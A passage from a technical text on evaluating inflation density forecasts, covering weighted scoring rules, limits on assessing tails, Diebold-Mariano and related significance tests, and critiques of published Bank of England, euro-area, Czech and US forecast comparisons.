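The evaluator should therefore fix the weights, including any threshold, before the first outcome is known. A threshold with a meaning of its own, such as 3% in the United Kingdom, is easier to defend than a percentile of the test sample. When inflation rises above 3%, the Bank of England's governor has to write an open letter to the government. If the threshold has to follow a changing level of inflation, the evaluator can use a fixed rule to compute it each quarter from data available when the forecasts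 were made. The weights should reflect users' losses from forecast errors. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) offers a score for decision makers with asymmetric preferences, with a weighted version for the tails or the centre.

When an evaluation begins after the outcomes are known, the best protection against choosing a threshold that favors one model is to plot the average threshold-weighted score against the threshold, as Allen suggests. As the threshold falls, the score approaches the ordinary CRPS, so each model's curve shows both its overall accuracy and its accuracy for high inflation. If one model's curve is lower everywhere, the choice of threshold doesn't affect the ranking.

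Even with fixed weights, a short record can favour the wrong model by chance. If inflation follows A's distribution, half of all ten-year records contain no year above 4%. In those records the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored log score do not depend on the outcomes, and C scores best because it gives the least probability to inflation above 4%. A forecast that gave zero probability to inflation above 4% would score even better.

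Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 100 observations per sample. The true distribution had a thick upper tail, and they compared two forecasts, a normal distribution and one halfway between the normal and the truth. The halfway forecast is better under any proper score. As the threshold rose, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored log score stopped favouring it and increasingly favoured the normal distribution. The unweighted scores have no threshold, so they avoid this problem.

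Weighted scores also don't generally make it easier to detect a better model. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that when one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test uses the sum of the ordinary log score differences. The lemma does not cover two wrong models, the usual case with inflation, but Lerch and colleagues found no consistent gain from weighting there either. The reason to use weights is that the user cares about a particular part of the distribution. If no outcome in the record exceeded the chosen threshold, the weighted score only shows which model put the least probability beyond it.

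### British fan charts against quantile regressions

In the comparison that found both sets of inflation forecasts well calibrated, Aikman and colleagues also tested whether the Bank of England's fan charts or their quantile regressions were more accurate. They turned each set of estimated quantiles into a skewed t density, which had done better than interpolating between the quantiles. For each forecast they then calculated

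d = w × [log f_fan(y) − log f_QR(y)],

where f_fan and f_QR are the densities that the fan chart and the quantile regression gave to the outcome. A positive d favours the fan chart. The table gives their results for inflation, with horizons in quarters.

| Horizon | Centre | Both tails | Right tail | Left tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92 | 2.47 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| 1 | 4.14 | 1.26 | 2.41 | 3.45 |
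| 4 | 2.75 | 1.84 | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 2.54 | 0.24 | 1.51 | 2.81 |
| 12 | 1.78 | −0.57 | −0.10 | 1.73 |

The fan charts lead in 18 of the 20 cells. Their lead in the tails shrinks as the horizon lengthens and disappears at three years, where the right-tail value is practically zero.

The slides that present these results do not define w or specify whether the values are average differences or test statistics. The usual weights in this test are φ(y) for the centre, 1 − φ(y)/φ(0) for both tails, Φ(y) for the right tail and 1 − Φ(y) for the left, with y standardised by its past mean and standard deviation. If the slides use these weights, the values cannot be averages. The right-tail and left-tail weights add up to 1, so those two averages would sum to the unweighted difference in log scores. The centre average divided by φ(0), plus the average for both tails, would give the same total. At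 horizon 0, however, the first sum is 6.6 and the second is 9.8.

The values also look too large to be averages. The centre weight never exceeds 0.4, so an average of 2.92 would mean that the fan chart typically gave the outcome more than a thousand times the density that the quantile regression did. The values are almost certainly test statistics, which are significant at the 5% level beyond about ±1.96. If so, the fan charts' lead is significant in twelve cells, including the centre at every horizon up to two years. In the right tail it is significant only up to one year, and in both tails combined only for the current quarter. Neither negative value is close to significant.

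The formula for d multiplies a log score difference by a weight. If that weight depends on the outcome, as it usually does, this is the test that forecasters can hedge, and a fan chart with too much probability above the centre could do well in the right-tail column without being a better forecast. The values for both tails are positive at every horizon up to two years, however, and with the usual weights this implies that the fan charts also have the better unweighted log score, which is proper. The evidence that the fan charts were better overall is therefore sound, but the evidence about either tail alone is weaker. A censored log score would show whether they were also better in each tail.

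The summary at the start of the slides is more favourable to the quantile regressions, which "outperform fans in some dimensions, especially in tails". For inflation, the table shows no such advantage, and according to the note beneath it, the fan charts were more accurate across the distribution. The summary fits the GDP growth results better. The quantile regressions lead there in both tails combined at horizons of one year or more, with values between −1.0 and −1.3, which are not significant if they are test statistics. The only significant result in their favour is −4.95 for the right tail in the current quarter.

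Aikman and colleagues call the fan charts' success with inflation "almost expected". One likely reason is that the Bank's staff know about announced changes in energy bills and taxes, which a regression on five predictors can't use. This knowledge helps most at short horizons. The regressions' forecast bands also seem too wide one month ahead. The band from the 10% to the 90% quantile almost always contained the outcome, whereas a correct band would miss one month in five. At three years the Bank's extra information helps little, and the thick tails of the skewed t may have helped the regressions during the 2021–2022 surge, which would explain why the fan charts' lead disappears. That explanation is hard to test with only one large surge in the sample.

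### What no score can detect

Even a well-chosen weight does not remove the limit noted under tail calibration, that no proper score can reliably detect a wrong extreme tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved it by extending an earlier result for the weighted CRPS. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail, and mix a small share λ of H into G to obtain the forecast M = (1 − λ)G + λH. With S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when G is true,

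S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The bracket does not depend on λ, so the penalty for M shrinks to zero as λ does. But far enough out, M's tail is as heavy as λ times H's tail, however small λ is.

Suppose G is model A and H is a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, centred on 2.5% with a scale of 1 point. Mixing 1% of H into A raises the expected CRPS by about two millionths of a percentage point and the expected log score by less than 0.01, but it raises the probability of inflation above 10% from 3 in 100 trillion to about 1 in 11,500. Weighting the upper tail doesn't help, because a threshold-weighted CRPS with weights of at most 1 can't penalise the mixture more than the ordinary CRPS does.

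For the same reason, an evaluator can't use a score to elicit the highest rate that inflation could reach. If a forecaster thinks inflation follows a distribution that reaches 10%, but sees a tiny chance that it follows one that reaches 20%, the highest possible rate is 20% however tiny the chance. The expected score changes gradually with that chance, so it can't jump from rewarding an answer of 10% to rewarding an answer of 20%. The same argument applies to the index that describes how slowly a heavy tail thins out.

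Using many scores at once does not help. Allen and colleagues considered a collection of proper scores that, taken together, always keep a fixed distance between the truth and any forecast with a heavier tail. They proved that whenever the truth has a heavier tail than the forecast G, the penalties for G across the collection have no upper limit. Such a collection can be used to detect a wrong tail but not to rank two forecasts with wrong tails, and ranking imperfect forecasts is the purpose of a score.

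For inflation, the theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because policymakers rarely need to know how a tail behaves in the limit. Given enough data, scores can still assess a 95% or 97.5% quantile, or the probability of inflation above 4%. Brehmer and Strokorb note that the average outcome beyond a high quantile, which financial risk managers call expected shortfall, is also easier to assess than the limit of the tail. Average inflation in the worst 5% of cases is 4.6% under A, 5.6% under B and 3.5% under C. A score can assess this average only together with the 95% quantile. Claims about inflation of 15% in a country that has not seen such rates for decades depend on the choice of tail shape, so evaluators should judge them by the reasons for that choice.

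## Choosing the test sample and judging whether a score difference is real

Two evaluators who score the same models with the same weights can rank them differently if they choose different test data. Even on the same data, a difference between two scores may be due to chance, and records of extreme inflation are usually too short to rule that out.

### Design choices that can change a ranking

Headline inflation includes food and energy, while core inflation usually leaves them out. US headline CPI inflation fell from 5.6% in July 2008 to −2.1% in July 2009, while core inflation fell only from 2.5% to 1.5%. In a year like that, a model with wide tails can gain a lot on headline data and nothing on core data. In the running example, suppose core inflation has the same mean as headline inflation but a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Model C, which is badly overconfident about headline inflation,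 would then be exactly right about core, so a ranking on one measure is weak evidence about the other.

The choice between year-on-year and annualised rates affects which outcomes count as extreme. An annualised monthly rate is how much prices would rise in a year if one month's change continued. If prices rise by 1 point more than expected in a single month, the annualised rate is about 12 points higher than expected for that month, and the year-on-year rate is 1 point higher for twelve months. If monthly price changes are independent with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the monthly surprise is four standard deviations. The year-on-year rate has a standard deviation of 0.87 points, so the same surprise leaves it below the 90% quantile of a forecast made a year ahead. The event would therefore count as extreme in a tail score for annualised rates but not in one for year-on-year rates.

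The formula for inflation also matters when inflation is high. Aikman and colleagues use the change in the logarithm of the price index instead of the percentage change, which lowers the British peak from 11.1% to 10.5%. At 2% inflation the two measures differ by 0.02 percentage points.

The UK's official CPI inflation rate is final when first published, whereas the US PCE and GDP price indices can be revised for years. The Bank of England compared its forecasts since August 2021 with both early and later data. The RMSE for CPI inflation was the same on both. For GDP growth in the current quarter, the RMSE was 0.5 percentage points against the first release and 1.4 against data published up to three years later.

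Data revisions can also change the result of a forecast comparison. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a software package for comparing forecasts, re-ran a comparison of US growth forecasts for 1985–2007. For the current quarter, professional forecasters had a 19% lower RMSE than an autoregression when measured against the initial data (p = 0.02), but only a 12% lower RMSE against data published a quarter later (p = 0.07). Predictors such as GDP are also revised, so a model estimated on today's data uses information that was not available when the forecast was due. A fair test gives each model only the data available on the forecast date.

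The estimation window mostly affects the spread of the forecasts. An expanding window uses all the data up to the forecast date, and a rolling window uses only the latest part, such as 60 quarters. Clark's shorter window reduced the excess width of forecasts after the 1970s, but after the recent surge a shorter window has the opposite effect. Twelve quarters of high inflation make up a fifth of a 60-quarter window and only about a tenth of one that began in 1997. A rolling-window model will forecast wider distributions than an expanding-window model until the surge drops out, and then narrower ones. Whether its score improves depends on whether the test period contains another surge.

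Many central-bank forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets, which complicates comparing them with models that forecast interest rates themselves. In August 2021, that path had Bank Rate rising by 0.45 percentage points, but the Bank of England went on to raise it by 5.15 points.

In *Learning from forecast errors*, a technical paper by Bank of England staff, Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) show that these inputs can reverse a ranking. They ran COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, without staff judgement and compared its inflation forecasts for 2015–2025 with the Bank's published ones. COMPASS's RMSE three years ahead was 8% lower than the Bank's when it received the Bank's assumptions and near-term forecasts, but 5% higher when it had to forecast these inputs itself.

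The assumptions also change over time. The Bank assumed constant interest rates in its headline projections until August 2004. It took oil and gas prices from futures markets until August 2019, then held them constant until November 2022, and then went back to futures prices. An average of its scores over a long period therefore mixes forecasts made under different assumptions.

### Counting the evidence

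In a hundred quarters, about five outcomes should fall below a correct 5% quantile. The 240 monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead over twenty years cover only about twenty non-overlapping periods. About one independent outcome should therefore fall below the quantile, and there is a 36% chance that none will.

For the running example, the table gives the approximate number of independent forecasts needed for an 80% chance of finding, at the 5% significance level, that model A is better than B or C.

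| Score | A against B (too wide) | A against C (too narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 75 | 55 |
| CRPS | 85 | 65 |
| Pinball loss at the 95% quantile | 160 | 140 |

Detecting the difference between the models takes about twice as many forecasts with the pinball loss at the 95% quantile as with the CRPS, even though the relative gap is much larger at that quantile. In 95% of periods, B's loss is only 0.04 higher than A's, but in the few periods of very high inflation, B's loss can be as much as 0.78 lower. The average difference depends heavily on those few periods, so it takes a long time to settle.

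Collecting 160 independent outcomes takes forty years for forecasts one quarter ahead and 160 years for non-overlapping forecasts a year ahead. Failing to find a significant difference in the tails is therefore little evidence that two models are equally good.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test of a score difference in 1995. Let d be the difference between two models' scores for the same outcome. The scores can be squared errors, pinball losses, CRPS values or log scores. For P forecasts with an average difference d̄, the statistic is

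DM = d̄ / √(V/P),

where V is the long-run variance of the differences. If the two models are equally accurate and P is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

When horizons overlap, the score differences of forecasts made h periods ahead are correlated up to h − 1 periods apart, and the long-run variance allows for this. With γ_j for the covariance between differences j periods apart, the original estimate is

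V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_{h−1}).

Suppose two models issue 12-month-ahead forecasts every month for twenty years. Their CRPS values are equal except during one energy shock, when the narrower model's CRPS is 0.5 higher for twelve consecutive months. The average difference is 12 × 0.5/240 = 0.025. Ignoring the overlap and using only γ₀ gives a standard error of 0.007 and a DM of 3.6, which appears to be strong evidence of a real difference. Adding the eleven covariances raises the standard error to 0.024 and cuts DM to 1.05 (p = 0.29).

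The corrected result makes sense because the record contains only one event that separates the models. A larger shock would not make the difference more statistically significant, since it would raise the average difference and the standard error in the same proportion.

The estimate of V is unreliable when P is small, and it can even be negative. In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying DM by

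√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P]

and comparing the result with a Student's t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is 0.95 in the example above, but only 0.63 for 31 forecasts made twelve quarters ahead, the number that Abiry and colleagues had.

The Harvey correction is often not enough. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasts of current-quarter US growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The test statistic was 2.79 in the original test and 2.76 in the Harvey version, both significant at the 5% level. The difference was not significant in four alternative tests designed for small samples.

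One of the four, the fixed-b test, uses more covariances with declining weights and a higher critical value. With b for the number of periods over which the weights decline, divided by P, the 5% critical value is approximately

1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³.

In the growth example b was 9/40, so the statistic of 2.26 was below the critical value of 2.64. The higher critical value allows for the error in estimating V, but it makes the test somewhat less able to detect real differences. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the small-sample tests when the methods disagree.

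Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2022), in *Density forecast comparison in small samples*, found in simulations that the standard test is also unreliable for density forecasts and fixed-b methods correct the problem. When they applied these methods to the ECB's survey of professional forecasters, the survey's inflation densities did not easily beat simple benchmarks, such as a normal distribution centred on the latest inflation rate.

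### The Giacomini-White version

Diebold and Mariano's test takes the forecasts as given. In 2006 Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed comparing whole forecasting methods instead, including the estimation window and the errors in the estimated coefficients. A good model with badly estimated coefficients can then lose to a simpler one, and a user of the forecasts needs to know when it does. Their theory requires estimation error to persist as the record grows, so it covers a rolling window but not, strictly, an expanding one.

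The simplest form of the Giacomini-White statistic is the same as DM. The conditional form tests whether something known on the forecast date predicts which method will do better. Suppose there are 80 one-quarter-ahead forecasts, 20 of them made just after a jump in energy prices. A narrow model's CRPS is 0.02 lower than a wide model's in the 60 ordinary quarters and 0.06 higher in the other 20. The average difference is zero, so DM is zero.

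For the conditional test, the evaluator squares the sum of the differences in each group, divides it by the sum of their squares and adds the two results. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08 within each group, the statistic is

1.2²/0.408 + 1.2²/0.2 = 10.7.

The test statistic exceeds 5.99, the 5% critical value for two groups, so the evaluator can reject equal accuracy (p = 0.005). The result supports using the narrow model in ordinary quarters and the wide one after energy shocks. But if the 20 quarters came from only two or three episodes, the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

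### Why results must be shown over time

A few years of unusual inflation can largely determine an average score. The Bank of England's RMSE for inflation one year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–2019 and 3.7 in 2022–2025. The mean squared error was therefore about 38 times as large in the later period, so an average over both periods mostly reflects the later one.

Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, reports the Bank's errors separately for 2014–2018 and 2019–2023, so each period's contribution can be calculated. At four quarters ahead, about 90% of the Bank's total squared error came from 2019–2023, and so did nearly 90% of its lead over an autoregression. At twelve quarters ahead, the Bank had a lower mean absolute error than the autoregression in the earlier years (0.88 against 1.35) but a higher one in the later years (3.06 against 2.93).

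The 2007–2009 recession likewise reversed a log score ranking in Clark and Ravazzolo's British growth forecasts.

A cumulative score plot reveals such episodes. It shows the running total of the score differences from the first forecast onwards. A steady slope means one model was consistently better, and a sudden step means a few outcomes decided the result. In the earlier example with 79 calm quarters and one quarter of 6% inflation, model C's lead over A on the log score would climb to about 12 points, and the 6% quarter would then turn it into a deficit of nearly 6. DM for the whole record is only 0.3, so the final average is poor evidence for either model.

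A plot cannot show whether a change in slope is more than chance. The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed in 2010, calculates the DM statistic in a rolling window and rejects equal accuracy if the statistic passes a threshold in any window. The threshold is higher than usual because the test checks many windows. When each window covers 30% of the record, the 5% threshold is about 3.0 instead of 1.96.

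Abiry and colleagues applied the same idea to bias, using 16-quarter windows. The Bank's wage forecasts one and two years ahead were significantly too high before the pandemic and significantly too low after it. These errors would partly cancel in an average over both periods. The test is limited because a 16-quarter window of two-year-ahead forecasts covers only two non-overlapping periods. It is better at showing that performance changed than at dating or explaining the change.

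### False winners

Comparing seven models with a benchmark at nineteen quantile levels and four horizons takes 532 tests. If all the models were equally accurate, about 27 of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level on average. These false positives would look convincing because neighbouring quantiles and horizons are scored against the same outcomes, so their tests tend to be significant together.

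Picking the best of many models can make a lucky lead look significant. If ten independent models are exactly as good as the benchmark, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better in a one-sided 5% test. Halbert White's 2000 reality check compares the best model's lead with the largest lead that luck would produce among all the models tried. Peter Hansen's 2005 version reduces the influence of obviously poor models, which can hide a good one. R-universe's *Reality Check and Predictive Ability Tests for Forecast Evaluation* (2026) lists a package that offers both tests, along with Giacomini and White's conditional test.

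These tests work only if the evaluator counts every model tried, including the discarded ones. Aikman and colleagues chose the predictors in their quantile regressions by searching for the lowest CRPS. If that search used the same years as their comparison with the Bank's fan charts, it gave the regressions an advantage, which makes the fan charts' lead on inflation more impressive.

### Two evaluations of the Bank of England's forecasts

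Coroneo tested the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014–2023 against a no-change forecast and an autoregression estimated on a rolling window of 60 quarters. Each half of the sample has only 20 quarters, so the fixed-b critical value is 2.57. Coroneo used squared error, absolute error and two asymmetric losses, one with a larger penalty for forecasts that were too high and the other for forecasts that were too low.

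The Bank's average loss was lower than the benchmarks' in almost every comparison, but its lead was often not significant. In 2014–2018, the lead was significant under all four losses only for the current quarter and eight quarters ahead. In 2019–2023, the results depended on the loss. Under absolute error, the Bank significantly beat the no-change forecast at every horizon and the autoregression up to four quarters ahead. Squared error gives more weight to the few very large misses of 2022, which makes the average difference harder to distinguish from chance.

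Coroneo argues that the forecast errors are only weakly dependent, because the correlation between them falls quickly as the gap grows from one quarter to four. This is convincing for forecasts one year ahead. For forecasts two and three years ahead, the correlation between errors four quarters apart was still above 0.4 in 2019–2023, so the results at those horizons deserve less confidence.

Coroneo compared the Bank's forecasts with a survey of about 30 professional forecasters, but had only one forecast per year at each horizon, or 20 observations. The Bank was significantly better in one of twelve comparisons (three horizons with four loss functions each). Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false rejection 46% of the time. These tests are not independent, so the exact figure differs, but a single significant result is weak evidence that the Bank was better.

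In the Bank's own toolkit, Abiry and colleagues use the Diebold-Mariano test with the Harvey correction to compare the Bank's forecasts with those of several models. They also run fluctuation tests and test whether forecasts were biased, whether past revisions predicted later ones, and whether the Bank misjudged relationships such as the effect of growth on inflation. For inflation, the number of observations falls from 43 for the current quarter to 31 at twelve quarters ahead, and those 31 span fewer than three non-overlapping twelve-quarter periods. Using the fixed-b critical values would make the longer-horizon results more reliable.

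Both evaluations score the Bank's modal projection, the single most likely path, rather than a distribution, although the mean minimises expected squared error. Coroneo notes that the same tests can compare predictive distributions.

The Bank of England has published its forecast evaluation toolkit as free software. Version 0.1.3 accepts density forecasts, but the accuracy measures are still RMSE, mean absolute error and median absolute error, according to the Bank's *A package for Forecast Evaluation*. The Bank's *Data Loading* documentation describes how the software stores and plots quantiles, draws samples from them and converts them to point forecasts. It says the sampling works well only with about 50 or more quantiles.

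An evaluator can calculate the pinball losses from the stored quantiles and pass the differences to Shin and Schor's package, whose tests accept any series of score differences.

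## Reading the published comparisons of inflation models

Scores are mainly useful for comparing a model with its benchmark within one study, because studies may measure inflation differently. For example, a forecasting model for the euro area and a similar one for the Czech Republic both have a CRPS of about 0.29 at three months. The euro-area score is in percentage points of year-on-year inflation, but the Czech score is in percentage points of monthly price change, where a miss of 0.29 points is about 3.5 points at an annual rate. At twelve months, the euro-area score rises to 0.93 because a year-on-year rate accumulates a year of surprises, while the Czech score is still 0.29 because a single month's change is about equally hard to predict at any horizon.

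### Quantile regression forests

Both models are quantile regression forests, a machine-learning method that combines many regression trees. Each tree sorts past months into groups through yes-or-no splits, such as whether expected inflation was above 2%. The forecaster finds the group that matches current conditions and takes the quantiles of the inflation rates that followed those months. A single tree fits its data too closely, so a forest pools hundreds. Each tree is grown from a random resample of the months, and each split is chosen from a random subset of the predictors.

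Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, in *Density forecasts of inflation*, used a forest of 500 trees with 60 predictors to forecast headline and core HICP inflation. They compared it with an equally weighted combination of 500 Bayesian vector autoregressions, each with inflation and four randomly chosen predictors. This benchmark is similar to the forest in most respects but is linear. They first estimated both on data up to December 2001, then re-estimated them every quarter and tested the forecasts up to December 2022. The table gives their CRPS results.

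| Months ahead | Headline, forest | Headline, autoregressions | Ratio | Core, forest | Core, autoregressions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

The forest is slightly worse for headline inflation and slightly better for core. The table has no significance tests, and the sample is too short to show whether gaps this small are real. Detecting a 5% gap in CRPS between models A and B took about 85 independent forecasts, while this sample contains about twenty non-overlapping years. Rounding can also hide a difference of up to 7% between two scores reported as 0.14.

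The last few quarters have a large effect on the headline averages. The sample has 81 twelve-month forecasts, so an average CRPS of 0.93 implies a total of about 75. If the CRPS averaged 5 points over the five quarters to the end of 2022, those quarters contributed a third of the total. In three-year rolling scores at the six-month horizon, the autoregressions forecast the rebound after the 2007–2009 recession better, the forest adapted faster to the low inflation before the pandemic, and both forecast the surge poorly. For core inflation, the forest scored better over most of the sample.

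At least part of the gain for core inflation seems to come from better-centred forecasts. The autoregressions failed the calibration test at horizons beyond three months because their core forecasts tended to be too high, especially in the decade before the pandemic. Both models passed for headline inflation, but the test used 1% critical values, so only a large fault would have made them fail.

Lenza and colleagues also compared the forest with the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters. For headline inflation a year ahead, the survey had a CRPS of 0.87, about 6% better than the forest. The forest did better on average inflation in the current calendar year, with a CRPS of 0.56 against the survey's 0.61 in the first quarter of the year, and 0.08 against 0.21 in the fourth.

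The forest probably scored better in that last comparison because its distributions were narrower around the outcome. By mid-October, forecasters know inflation for about nine of the year's twelve months, so little uncertainty remains. The survey's ranges are half a point wide, but a forecaster who spread all the probability evenly across the correct range would still score about 0.08 on average. Coarse ranges therefore explain little of the survey's 0.21. Respondents, or the averaging across them, probably left too much probability in neighbouring ranges. Each side also had an advantage, since the forest used revised data and the survey's respondents could use news about future taxes and energy bills.

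The Czech forest comes from the Czech National Bank. In *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026) used 72 predictors, with extra weight on German and other foreign indicators. They trained the model on data from May 2002 to December 2010 and tested it on monthly consumer price changes up to September 2025. The main benchmark was a combination of about 500 linear quantile regressions. The table gives score ratios against this benchmark for headline inflation.

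| Months ahead | RMSE, forest's median | RMSE, reweighted point forecast | CRPS, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The forest's distribution is up to 5% better than the linear one and never clearly worse. At three months its median is only 1% more accurate but its CRPS is 5% better, which suggests that the gain there is mainly in spread or shape. At twelve months the forest's median has a higher RMSE than the linear model's, while the CRPS is equal. A few large errors affect RMSE much more than CRPS, so that pattern alone doesn't show that the forest's spread is better.

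### Large misses and accurate tails

The middle column of the Czech table comes from the study's main innovation, a point forecast that is a weighted average of the forest's 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. Each month Blaha and colleagues chose the weights that would have given the smallest squared errors over the latest twelve months, counting an error from six months earlier half as much as a new one. When inflation has been running above the median forecast, the weights move towards the upper quantiles and the point forecast rises.

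The method lowered the RMSE by 5% to 8% relative to the forest's median. The forest's mean is a fairer benchmark because the mean minimizes expected squared error, and the method lowered the RMSE by 3% to 9% relative to it. Most of the improvements were statistically significant in a Diebold-Mariano test. However, the winning set of quantiles was the best of three that Blaha and colleagues tried on the same test data.

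Limits on the weights also limit the correction. The 90% quantile can receive at most 15% of the weight and the 75% quantile at most 35%, while the 25% quantile must keep at least 15%. If the forecast distribution is normal, the point forecast can therefore rise above the median by at most 0.33 standard deviations. With model A's distribution it could reach at most 2.83%, which would still have been far too low in a year of 10% inflation.

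The reweighting changes only the point forecast. It leaves every quantile unchanged, so the CRPS and the pinball loss at the 95% quantile don't change either. The experiment therefore did not test whether the method forecasts the tails better, although the method used tail quantiles and reduced the errors in the surge years.

A large error in a central forecast shows that something unusual happened or that the centre was wrong, but not how well the forecaster predicted the tail. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2.5% and inflation reaches 8%. Both medians miss by 5.5 points, so their squared errors are the same. If one forecaster put the 95% quantile at 4% and the other at 7%, their pinball losses at that level are 3.80 and 0.95. To judge the tail, an evaluator needs the forecaster's stated quantiles and many outcomes to compare them with.

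Comparisons with official forecasts often cover only point forecasts, because for many years the institutions published no distributions. Lenza and colleagues compared the forest's median with the Eurosystem staff projections for headline inflation. At six months their RMSEs were almost equal (0.92 and 0.94), but at twelve months the staff's was lower (1.65 against 1.97). Five misses of 6 points among 80 otherwise perfect forecasts would produce an RMSE of 1.5, so the twelve-month figures mostly measure who missed the surge by less. They can't show whether the staff or the model better estimated the chance of 8% inflation.

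Although the Czech forest's monthly forecasts passed a calibration test on the whole sample, its upper tail was too low during the 2021–2023 surge, when year-on-year inflation exceeded the 95% quantile of the six-month-ahead forecast. Part of the reason is that a forest builds its distribution from past outcomes, so no quantile can be higher than the highest rate in the training data, and inflation had been low and stable for years. The euro-area model is less limited in this way because Lenza and colleagues fitted a skewed t distribution, whose tail extends beyond the data, to the forest's quantiles.

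The same mechanism complicates one of the Czech study's policy conclusions. Blaha and colleagues measure upside pressure as the distance from actual inflation up to the 95% quantile. This distance has been larger on average since mid-2024 than before the pandemic, which they take as a sign that risks remain tilted upwards. But the surge months are now in the training data and would raise the upper quantile even if current risks were back to normal. A longer record of outcomes near or above the new quantile would help to distinguish the two explanations.

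### Claims about the upper tail

Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026) make the clearest claim of a gain in the upper tail, in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*. They summarised 116 monthly US series from 1973 to 2023 with seven common factors, including one for financial conditions and one for inflation. Each factor's volatility can move with its level. When the inflation factor rises, its uncertainty usually rises too, which stretches the upper tail of price forecasts much more than the lower one.

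Their benchmark was quantile regression at four levels (5%, 25%, 75% and 95%) on the latest value of the series and an index of financial conditions, with a skewed t distribution fitted to the four predicted quantiles. They compared the models' twelve-month-ahead forecasts of 24 consumer price series, using the quantile-weighted CRPS with the upper-tail weight t². The factor model did better on 22 of the 24, and 16 of the differences were significant. The median score ratio was 0.83. The table lists six of the series, with the share of outcomes at or below the factor model's 95% quantile for each.

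| PCE price series | Score ratio | Share at or below the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| All consumer prices | 0.83 | 94% |
| Goods | 0.80 | 94% |
| Services | 0.63 | 99% |
| Food bought for the home | 0.88 | 92% |
| Petrol and other energy goods | 0.98 | 97% |
| Financial services and insurance | 1.27 | 100% |

Coverage was consistent with 95% for 17 of the 24 series. According to Caldara and colleagues, the upper tails were too wide for all of the other seven. They call this conservative because it produces too many warnings but few missed risks. But the extra warnings are a problem for a firm whose insurance is expensive relative to its losses, as the earlier cost-loss table showed for model B.

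The levels between the median and 90% dominate the upper-tail score, so a score ratio of 0.83 does not mean that the 95% quantile is 17% more accurate. On the nineteen levels used here, the 90% and 95% levels contribute only 14% of the score for a forecast like model A, so even eliminating all the loss at both would not cut the score by 17%. Much of the gain must therefore come from the median and the upper-middle quantiles. The services result supports this reading, since one of the largest gains occurs with a 95% quantile that inflation almost never exceeded.

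The main comparison is also in-sample, which favours the factor model. Its parameters and factors are estimated from the full record, so a forecast dated 1978 draws on data from decades later. The benchmark is also estimated from the full record, but it has only three coefficients per quantile, so it can benefit much less. Caldara and colleagues repeated the comparison out of sample over 2007–2019 for four series, including total consumer prices. They describe the rankings as broadly robust, but that period ends before the inflation surge.

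The 558 monthly forecasts cover only about 46 non-overlapping years, so coverage rates are imprecise as well. Even if the 95% quantile were correct, there would be a 9% chance that inflation never exceeded it in 46 independent years.

*Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting* compared quantile vector autoregressions, which model the quantiles of several series jointly, with tougher benchmarks: vector autoregressions with constant variance, GARCH and stochastic volatility. The comparison covered 112 monthly US variables over 40 years, at horizons of 1 to 12 months. The quantile models often did significantly better and almost never significantly worse, but the gains were concentrated outside prices. Adding common factors helped in some cases, mostly in the labour market. For inflation, the study suggests that quantile models are a safe choice but gives little reason to expect a large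 gain from them.

Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, combined four quantile regressions for US CPI inflation, each with coefficients that change over time. The simplest used only past inflation, and the others added long-term inflation expectations, the unemployment gap and import prices. At each of nineteen quantile levels, a further regression combined the four forecasts with weights that also change over time. The weights start equal and can turn negative, so the method can subtract a forecast whose errors resemble another's.

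Each model's cumulative score was divided by that of the simplest model, at one and four quarters ahead. One quarter ahead, the combination had the lowest ratio for most of the period on both the unweighted and upper-tail CRPS. On the lower-tail CRPS, the largest single model led at first, but most models were close together by the end. Four quarters ahead, the combination led on all three scores in the second half of the period.

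The test ran from the second quarter of 2014 to the end of 2019, which is 23 quarters of low and steady inflation. About one outcome should fall above a correct 95% quantile in that time, and there is a 31% chance that none will. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the sample has fewer than six non-overlapping periods. The result reasonably supports combining models in calm times, but it is weak evidence about inflation-at-risk.

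Using the simplest model as the denominator also makes every other model in the chart look better. The gain from combining models is better measured against the best single model, which a reader can do by dividing the combination's ratio by that model's ratio. If the combination had a ratio of 0.90 and the best single model 0.92, combining would have gained about 2%, not 10%.

### Evidence from prediction markets

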